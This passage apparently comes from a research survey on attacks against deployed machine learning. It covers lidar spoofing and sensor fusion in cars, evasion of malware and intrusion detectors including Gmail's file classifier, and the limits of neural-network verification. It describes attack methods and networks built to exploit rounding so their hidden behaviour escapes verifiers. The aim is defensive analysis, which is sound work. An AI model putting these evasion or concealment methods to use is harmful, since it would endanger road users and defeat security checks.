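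Lidar attacks can also affect localisation. A car can find its position by comparing its lidar scan with a stored map. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three popular algorithms it attacked. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a car that relied on the result could steer off the road even if its detector worked correctly.

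### Does a second kind of sensor help?

A car with both a camera and a lidar should be harder to fool, since an object that disappears from one may remain visible to the other. Zhang and colleagues report that, in benchmarks, systems that combine data from several sensors (sensor fusion) do resist attacks on a single sensor better. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system with fusion. Many published success rates may therefore be too high for cars that use fusion.

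The benefit of sensor fusion depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors. For example, an attack might make the camera miss an obstacle 90% of the time, while the lidar misses it 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only 4.5% of them (0.9 × 0.05). If it brakes only when both agree, it misses 90.5%. The "either" rule therefore protects better against hidden obstacles, but it also lets an attacker stop the car by creating a false object in just one sensor. Stored traffic signs involve the same tradeoff.

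Most modern fusion networks learn from training data how much weight to give each sensor, instead of using such a simple rule, and an attacker may be able to exploit the learned weighting. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates only the lidar but defeated all eight algorithms it was tried on, including some that also used a camera. It also covers another study in which a timing error alone, a one-frame delay in the lidar, cut the accuracy of 3D detection by 88.5% because the network was combining data from two different moments.

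One object can also affect several sensors at once. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports that a single, physically plausible 3D object degraded both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine a camera with lidar. The test used a standard set of driving recordings, so it doesn't show what a complete car would have done. The survey also describes a single object designed to fool camera, lidar and radar together. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight attacks on cameras and three on radar, but only on one sensor at a time.

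Sensor fusion is still useful because it forces an attacker to do more. It helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. The second lens of a stereo camera gives little protection, since one bad image ruins the result computed from both. A second lidar of the same type may also add little. Sato and colleagues note that an attacker could use several lasers at once, and that only one lidar is likely to scan each area around a car.

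### Choosing sensors, checking them and slowing down

The evidence favours lidars with random timing and fingerprinting, which Sato and colleagues consider essential. These features rule out the simplest attacks and make the others harder. Some manufacturers use no lidar. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla's driving systems, for example, deliberately omit both lidar and radar. Such a car avoids laser attacks on lidar but has no independent measurement of distance when its cameras are wrong.

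Plausibility checks compare a reading with other information the car already has. If an obstacle jumps 12 metres closer in a tenth of a second, it would have to be moving at 120 metres per second, so the software can treat the jump as suspect. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose checking how similar the competing matches in a stereo image are, because several equally good matches suggest a repeating pattern. For localisation, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the position estimated from lidar with an estimate from motion sensors inside the car, which a laser can't reach. This check detected the paper's own attack and greatly reduced the position error.

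However, every check takes time. Half a second of a striped pattern was enough to cause emergency braking, so a check that prevents this must delay the brakes or overrule them within that time. At 60 km/h, a car that waits half a second for confirmation travels 8 metres closer to an obstacle that may be real. A check that discards suspicious obstacles would be worse, because an attacker could use it to hide a real one. A safer design uses the check to reduce confidence in the sensor and lets the planner respond with moderate braking.

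Detecting an attack on a lidar is easier than recovering the scene in front of the car. Sato and colleagues expect the random scatter of points from a removal attack to be easy to detect. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the scattered points contain almost no information about the real scene. Its method recovers the scene from the raw light signal, which requires access to the data before the lidar converts it into a list of points. Without such a method, detecting the attack shows only that the car has lost a sensor.

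Slowing down is then a sensible response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only about 5 from 30 km/h. In the Horizon tests at 30 km/h, the detector still found the pedestrian in 22% of scans at 10 to 20 metres and 33% at less than 10 metres. Those detections come too late at 60 km/h but could be early enough at 30 km/h if the tracker accepts an object that is detected only intermittently. The car should slow gradually where it can, because a hard stop triggered by an attacker would endanger the traffic behind.

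Handing over to a driver works only if the driver has time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study in which patterns on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane faster than a driver could react, so a warning would have come too late. Handover is more useful for a lasting fault, such as a blocked camera or a jammed lidar, if the car slows down while the driver takes control. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs enough working sensors to pull over safely after it loses one.

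## Do attackers of deployed malware and intrusion detectors use these methods?

The attackers in studies of cars, radios and scanners are mostly hypothetical, but security software faces real ones every day. A malware detector examines a file and decides whether it is harmful. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts administrators to signs of an attack. Traditional products look for signatures, which are patterns from known threats, and newer ones add machine learning to catch threats that match no signature. If criminals used inputs optimised by methods such as projected gradient descent, security companies should be among the first to see them. The published evidence suggests that attackers mostly use simpler tricks, though a successful optimised attack would be hard to recognise.

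### Why a small change is the wrong measure

Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker has no reason to change only a few of them. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a file is still malware if it does its damage after 1,000 of its bytes have been changed. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) similarly criticises general-purpose defences because they protect only against small changes.

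A single wrong byte can stop a program from running, and a computer discards a packet whose header is faulty. A single limit ε on the size of the change therefore cannot define the right perturbation set, which contains every file that still runs and does the same harm, or all valid traffic that still carries out the attack.

Most detectors work on a list of numbers, called features, computed from the file or traffic rather than on the raw data. One feature might be the length of the longest packet in a connection. In a feature-space attack, the researcher changes these numbers directly. In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the file or traffic itself, which changes the features.

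For example, a connection with four packets of 100, 100, 100 and 500 bytes has a maximum packet length of 500 bytes and an average of 200. A feature-space attack might raise the maximum to 900 bytes and leave the average unchanged so that the detector classifies the connection as harmless. But no such connection exists, because the other three packets would have to total −100 bytes. If the attacker lengthens the largest packet to 900 bytes, the average rises to 300, which may make the detector more likely to flag the connection.

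Many features of network traffic depend on one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) explains that an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some features are yes-or-no flags with no values in between. Others describe the replies from the victim's computer, which the attacker doesn't control. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that a given piece of malware may have no working variant that evades a given detector, in which case every attack method fails.

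Feature-space results can therefore overstate or understate how vulnerable a detector is. They include successes that no real file or connection could reproduce, and a small ε excludes large changes that an attacker could easily make.

### An attack on Gmail's file sorter

Nasr and colleagues tested a problem-space attack on a detector in daily use. Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. After a quick check for signatures, classifiers identify each file's type and send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it sends a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner, that scanner may miss the threat.

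Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights, so anyone could run a white-box attack. The table shows how often the attack made Magika misidentify a file. In the last two rows, the attack has to transfer from substitute networks.

| Target | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published network, files may stop working | The exact weights | 5 | 90% |
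| Published network, files must keep working | The exact weights | 13 | 90% |
| Same design, retrained from a different random start | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Network with a secret key | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Requiring files to keep working raised the number of bytes from 5 to 13, so it was a weak obstacle in this case. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded on all seven file formats tested.

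The 90% refers to files Magika misidentified, not malware that reached an inbox. To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues, with Google's permission, emailed their own Gmail account a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to get past an older file-type check. They sent the file without its normal extension, which would stop some computers from opening it. The test shows that an error in one component can defeat the whole pipeline, but one PDF is little evidence of how often that would happen.

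The team then tested adversarial training as a defence. Training against changes of 10 bytes cut Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes cut it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded almost every time. Retraining the network and keeping the new weights secret helped against an attacker who used one substitute network. But when the attacker trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack became nearly as effective as one on the published weights.

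The defence that worked scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. Changing one byte of the file then changes several of the network's inputs in ways that an attacker without the key can't predict. More rounds would protect the secret better but would leave too little structure for the network to recognise. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed this defence in Gmail.

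The drop from 90% to 20% reflects both the attacker's loss of access to the weights and the scrambled input. The scrambling still accounts for much of the drop, because secret weights alone did not stop an attacker with many substitute models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and weights, or by trying a very large number of files on the real system.

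Other commercial detectors vary widely in how well they resist evasive malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several programs to generate such malware and submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that ran each one through 70 antivirus engines. Generators designed against EMBER, a public detector, lowered its scores effectively. Most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the same files, but some of the other engines missed many of them. Similarly, in the tests on commercial cars, most attacks that worked on public detectors failed on the cars.

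### The case that criminals don't need gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers defeat machine learning with simple tactics and that companies therefore have little reason to prioritise defences against optimised inputs. The team, which includes researchers from universities and companies such as Meta, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

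Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small set of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

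In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages rather than optimisation. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

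Attackers also have to defeat the whole system, not just its neural network. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers block bulk attacks, such as repeated probing, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter's verdict draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which part of a message caused it.

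Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after using full access to the software to attack deployed systems with millions of users. They found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than optimised ones and just as hard to stop. The weaknesses were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the team recommends blocking anyone who submits several bad inputs.

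*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that 4.1% gave outsiders the access that a white-box attack needs, and 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. About 37% allowed outsiders no queries at all, around 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks the paper compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, so they would work only on systems that allow more queries. The survey covers many industries, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity.

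### Would anyone notice?

These findings are better evidence that simple attacks work than that optimised ones don't happen. An evasion that succeeds raises no alarm, and an investigator who later finds the file can't easily tell whether its author used gradients, luck or experience. The phishing sample also contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would exclude any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently accepted it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients" but write that nobody can prove it yet.

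More recent statements add little. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that there are "very few cases" in which real adversaries used gradients to harm a production system. A May 2026 paper on intrusion detection says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it relies on the 2022 work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks, but that category includes attacks that don't use gradients.

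Automation could also change which attacks take the least effort. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that optimised attacks can run automatically at scale if the attacker can turn the computed changes into working files. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains a general policy for choosing changes instead of running a separate optimisation for each malware sample, and uses the same policy to harden detectors.

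These tools automate optimisation, which may be the least important part of the work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that optimisation takes fewer resources than engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. REPLICANT still needs a stock of changes that leave the malware working. But the Gmail study shows that an attack can take little effort when the target's weights are public and the file format leaves room for changes. Criminals would have had a reason to use gradients there, because misleading the sorter was easier than deceiving a specialised scanner.

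### Attacks on network monitors

Intrusion detectors are harder to attack. They run inside the victim's network and report to its administrators, so an outsider can't see their features or outputs. An attacker who could see the outputs would already have broken into the system and, as elShehaby and Matrawy argue, could evade the detector by trial and error.

A review of attacks published since 2022 picked out three as the most practical, all of which alter real traffic. One makes random changes without any feedback, which can make the traffic easier to detect. Another infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these vary with network load, and the attacker has to stay connected for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery. The third trains a substitute detector on captured traffic, but its evaluation gave the attacker half of the target detector's training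 data.

The pair also tested whether frequent updates help. They trained three kinds of detector on a public dataset of network traffic, computed gradients on one day, and used them to attack both that day's detector and versions retrained one and two days later. Accuracy fell sharply on the first day. After one retraining, all three detectors were back above 90% accuracy, although the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

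This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much retraining helps. The attacker computed gradients on a single old model, whereas the attackers in the Gmail study overcame retraining by attacking many substitute models at once. The traffic also changed from day to day, so retraining may have changed the detectors more than it would in a stable office network. The experiment covered only three days and used feature-space attacks, which may not produce valid traffic.

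A second paper by elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, compared about 2,200 detector configurations. Small networks with fewer features were generally harder to attack. At the largest perturbation, the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than 50% of the time against deep networks with all 123 features, even when those had been adversarially trained. The small network also detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

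Using fewer features gives an attacker fewer numbers to change, which is a sound reason to prefer the small network, but part of its advantage may not be real. The networks with ReLUs resisted attack much better than those with smoother functions, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking. They tested only gradient-based attacks, so their results don't show how the small network would fare against a transfer attack or against random changes, which they consider the more practical threat.

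### Harden, check, hide or update

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to decide whether a hardened model is worth its cost. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that hardening sacrifices, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, hardening pays if

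p · r · (A − z) > (1 − p) · z

The left side is the harm from the attacks that hardening stops, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors. The assumption that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds favours hardening. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to p · A > z. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening may sacrifice at most 0.95 percentage points.

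Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered Magika's accuracy by two percentage points. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the training is worthwhile only if about 2% of all files are optimised attacks, which seems far higher than the real share. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, about one file in 5,000 is enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on the share of files that are optimised attacks and the relative harm of a successful one, which few companies know.

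Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first try ordinary security measures, such as requiring registration before anyone can query a model, adding rules that don't use machine learning, checking a random sample of decisions by hand, and retraining regularly. In one of their cases, researchers copied a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint and used the copy to evade the original. Other parts of Proofpoint's detection system still worked, so the overall risk stayed low. In another case, criminals defrauded a Chinese tax office of $77 million by passing its face recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes. In-person registration or a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy there than a hardened network.

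Antivirus software on customers' computers is an exception. Anyone can buy the product and study it, so hiding the model doesn't work for long. Researchers did this with the antivirus product Cylance and found a way to make malicious files pass as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few viable remedies for such products. One approach is a monotonic detector, whose maliciousness score never falls as a file gains features, so an attacker can't make a file look safer just by adding material to it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that earlier detectors of this type lost a lot of accuracy, and it proposes a different design with a robustness guarantee.

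A company that runs its detector on its own servers can keep the weights secret, limit repeated attempts, and avoid using a network that it has also published, as Gmail did. Hiding the model delays attackers but fails if the weights leak or the attacker can build good substitutes, so a second, independent check on important files is still useful. For a network monitor that gives outsiders no feedback, regular retraining is a sensible first step, because the detector needs it anyway to keep up with new kinds of attack.

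Raff and colleagues warn that as companies close the easier routes, adversarial attacks will eventually take the least effort. Checking random decisions by hand can help a company notice this change, but detecting rare attacks requires large samples. If 1,000 randomly chosen decisions include no attack, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 5,000 with the same confidence would take about 15,000 checks by people who can recognise an optimised file.

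## Does a proof about a network hold for the system that runs it?

A proof covers every input in a set, but it applies to a mathematical description of the network, which differs from the running system. Chips round their results, cameras take pictures that no model predicted, and aircraft don't follow their equations of motion exactly.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The annual verification competition gives the broadest picture of what the tools can do. According to Ladner and colleagues, the main part of the 2026 contest had 24 tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 for the year before. The 24 tasks contained 3,373 instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples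 to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million adjustable numbers. Time limits ran from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network, on one rented machine. The winner's results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Adjustable numbers | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
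|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, the winner one and Vibecheck none. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect answer is a false proof. A bug in the code that writes out counterexamples caused some of Agate's.

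The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. They may well be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks, and nobody checked its reasoning on this one.

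Checked proofs would remove the need to rely on rival tools. The verifier would record every case it considered and the bound that settles it, and a small separate program would check each step. Ladner and colleagues want to require such proofs eventually. The proofs take time and storage, since a hard problem can split into a very large number of cases. They also protect only against mistakes in the verifier, so if the description of the network is wrong, a checked proof is wrong about the real system.

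### Why 94% is not a success rate in use

An instance counts as settled when a tool either proves the property or shows that it is false. The winner settled 94% of instances and proved the property in 59%. Both figures depend on the mix of tasks. The sentence classifier supplies almost a third of all instances, and the winner settled every one. Without that task, the share it settled falls to 91%. The classifier is a small network that reads the output of a much larger language model, and the proofs don't cover the language model.

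The people who propose tasks also choose networks and perturbation sets that suit the contest. For object detection, they replaced most of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. For the vision transformers, they used few layers and removed instances that a simple verifier could prove or where an attack succeeded. Some of these choices make the contest harder and others make it easier, so the final percentage is weak evidence about any particular product.

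The camera-motion task shows how small a perturbation set can be. A network identifies indoor objects in 32-by-56-pixel images, and the property to be proved is that its answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. In Ladner and colleagues' example, the camera moves up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns up to 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. Covering one centimetre would take 500 such proofs end to end, for one object, one starting view and one direction.

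The winner still found counterexamples in six of the 100 instances. These counterexamples may not correspond to any real movement, because the task lets each pixel vary independently within its own range.

### When the chip rounds

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but chips keep only a limited number of digits. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1001 to 1000. If it computes 1000 − 1000 + 1 instead, it gets 1. A verifier could correctly prove that the exact sum exceeds 0.5, and the calculator could still output 0.

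Real chips do the same with larger numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to attack two small image classifiers. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that the network's answer was stable. They then took the image covered by that proof that came closest to changing the answer, and made random changes of about two ten-millionths to its pixels until rounding error changed the answer. This worked in 82 of 320 cases. They tried five methods of computing the same layers on processors and graphics cards, and the attack worked at least once with each. It worked most often with a method that is faster but makes larger rounding errors.

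The attack searched for images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 doesn't measure how often ordinary proofs fail. A second verifier with looser bounds proved 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, which accidentally protected it from the attack. Jia and Rinard could fool that verifier too when they chose the network's weights.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network can behave completely differently from the one in the proof. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network could produce. The deployed network's output can vary because the order in which a machine adds numbers depends on its hardware, its software and how many inputs it processes at once, and can even change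 from run to run. They prove that interval arithmetic and the methods based on it can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

To test existing verifiers, they built networks specifically to exploit the deployment environment. They started with a digit classifier that is 98.11% accurate and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. When the sum comes out differently, the network misclassifies nearly everything and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. They tried the networks that depend on the order of addition in eight environments, and tested eight verifiers in ten configurations:

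| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | The one chosen as the trigger | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Processing images on a graphics card ten at a time instead of one at a time raised the accuracy of one of these networks from 0.11% to 98.11%. No verifier configuration detected every such network, so none of the verifiers was practically sound. The verifiers included β-CROWN, which the 2026 winner builds on.

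Ordinary training is unlikely to produce huge weights that cancel exactly, so these results don't suggest that honestly trained networks hide such behaviour. The risk comes from a supplier who wants a harmful network to pass verification. Testing accuracy on the deployed machine would have exposed these particular networks, but a supplier could restrict the errors to a few chosen inputs. Searching for extreme weights may not help either, because, as Jia and Rinard point out, an attacker can replace one extreme factor with several layers that each multiply by 10.

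### Paying for rounding errors

Engineers can require a proof to hold with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard bound for adding n numbers one at a time:

error ≤ γ · (|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single addition, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the absolute values of 1,000 numbers add up to 100, the error in their sum is at most 0.006. For 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, the formula gives a bound of 4, which is large enough to cover an output of 0 instead of the correct 1. The bound is the same for any order of addition.

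A margin based on the worst-case rounding error is pessimistic. The possible error accumulates across layers, so in a deep network the required margin could grow until few properties are provable. Guessing a margin takes less work but offers no guarantee. Jia and Rinard warn against proving a property for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999, because an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the effect of rounding.

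A verifier can compute tighter bounds when the deployment environment is fixed. If the machine always adds numbers in the same known order, the verifier can follow that order, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. These assumptions rule out some parallel calculation, and a new chip or software library may require a new proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) are more recent attempts to deal with rounding.

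Another remedy is to use coarser numbers. Suppose every weight is a multiple of 0.01 and every value it multiplies is a multiple of 0.1. Each exact sum is then a multiple of 0.001, so if the chip's error stays below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest 0.001 recovers the exact answer, and the verifier and the chip agree. But the network has to work with less precision, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks.

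The competition can't avoid the rounding problem either, because a counterexample near the limit may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample missed violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule gives an answer valid for every machine.

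### A generated runway

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs with known ranges. For a network that takes camera images, engineers would have to specify every combination of pixels that looks like a real scene, which nobody can do directly.

To verify a controller that steers a small aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network. The controller estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The replacement network is a generator, trained together with a second network that learns to distinguish its images from the training images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much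 of the dashed centreline is visible.

Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The team could then divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into cells and follow them through time, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

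The proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) covers only images that a small generator network can produce. This network imitates the original generator, which was too complex to verify. To simplify the problem further, software shrinks each 200 × 360 colour image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The original generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. If those images contained no standing water or parked vehicles, the proof is no evidence of how the controller would respond to either.

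To measure how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues find the closest image it can produce to each training image. If most of these distances are small, the generator covers the training images well. An analyst could also verify the controller for every image within that distance of a generated one, which would bring most of the training images into the proof. But the generator had reduced the problem to four inputs, and this would add changes to 128 pixels. The proof still wouldn't cover conditions missing from the training images.

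Generators can be inaccurate in other ways too. In one competition task, a generator must draw a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools found 12 of 21 cases in which the estimate could fall outside the accepted range. The error could come from either network, but the pair cannot be trusted for those inputs.

### Giving the variation a physical meaning

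The generator's two extra numbers have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't say which weather or lighting the proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. The paper's model reproduced unseen images more faithfully than earlier generators that had up to 130 times as many parameters.

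They also combined several methods to verify a car's emergency braking. The procedure first simulates many random cases to find failures. It then bounds the car's motion forward in time, considering several time steps together to tighten the bounds, and works backwards from collisions. With an earlier generator of greyscale images, it determined whether each starting state was safe, while the best previous verifier had left 38% undecided. On colour images, which nobody had verified before, it decided over 80% of starting states using the new model.

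As in the competition, "settled" includes failures, and the procedure marks a whole cell as unsafe if the search finds one unsafe start in it. The physical ranges make the assumptions easier to judge, but the training images are simulated, and the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in such models also occur in real systems. That evidence makes the counterexamples more useful but can't show that the model includes every important failure.

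### Proofs without a time limit

Following a system step by step takes longer as the period grows, and the bounds become looser. A Lyapunov function avoids this by playing the part of energy. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. Let x be the state of the system, with 0 as the target, and let x′ be the state one step later. The function V must satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than 0

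throughout a region where V is below some limit c. A system that starts in the region can never leave it, because V would have to rise, and it approaches the target. The verifier has to check only a single step from every state.

For example, suppose the physics is x′ = 1.2x + u, so the state drifts away from 0 when the control input u is zero. A controller that sets u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x. Each step then reduces V = x² to a quarter of its value, so all the conditions hold.

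For learned controllers, V is often a neural network as well. Engineers join the controller, the model of the physics and V into one network and use a verifier to prove that V falls. One competition task does this for a simulated quadrotor drone with six state variables. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. Two tools settled every instance, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12, and no other tool proved any. Each proof applies only to the states in its ring, so engineers need proofs for enough rings to cover the whole region.

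Sometimes a system only needs to stay safe, even if it never settles at a target. This can be proved with an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set is safe and leads to another state in the set. By induction, a system that starts inside the set is then safe after any number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses this kind of induction to prove its collision avoidance guarantee.

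A second competition task checks both conditions for learned invariant sets in control problems with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples for the other six. The task includes each set before and after fine-tuning, so the even split is consistent with fine-tuning repairing every faulty set, but the published totals don't separate the two versions.

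### When the physics is slightly wrong

These proofs depend on the equation for x′. Suppose that in the example, wind or an error in the model can shift the next state by up to 0.1. After one step, the distance from the target is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. The distance is guaranteed to shrink only when |x| is above 0.2, so the proof no longer shows that the system reaches the target, only that it ends up within about 0.2 of it. The set of states with |x| ≤ 1 is still invariant, because the next state is at most 0.6 from the target. If the shift can reach 0.6, the next state can be at 1.1, and the set is no longer guaranteed to be invariant.

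An error in the equation itself can be worse. If the true factor is 1.8 instead of 1.2, the same controller gives x′ = 1.1x and the system moves steadily away from its target. The proof is still correct for the original equation, but it doesn't apply to the real system.

Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring V to fall by a minimum amount. If the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most δ, and V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, V has to fall by more than L·δ in the model. Close to the target, V is already almost zero and can't fall that far, so the guarantee has to exclude a small region around the target. With a larger δ, fewer controllers also pass, so engineers may have to accept a slower or more cautious one.

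For the quadrotor, the physics model is a small neural network that approximates the standard equations, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof about a real drone would need a bound on the network's error in approximating the equations, and another on the equations' error in describing the drone. A verifier can help establish the first bound, but only measurements on the drone can show how well the equations fit. These proofs also describe the state only at separate time steps, so engineers have to show that nothing dangerous happens in between.

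### Checking the assumptions during operation

A run-time monitor checks whether the conditions behind a proof still hold. In the example, it would predict the next state as 0.5x and compare that with the measured one. A difference above 0.1 means the proof no longer applies, and the monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. The handover must come early enough for the backup to work. If |x| is 0.3, the system has room to recover before |x| reaches 1, but at 0.95 one bad step may push it past 1.

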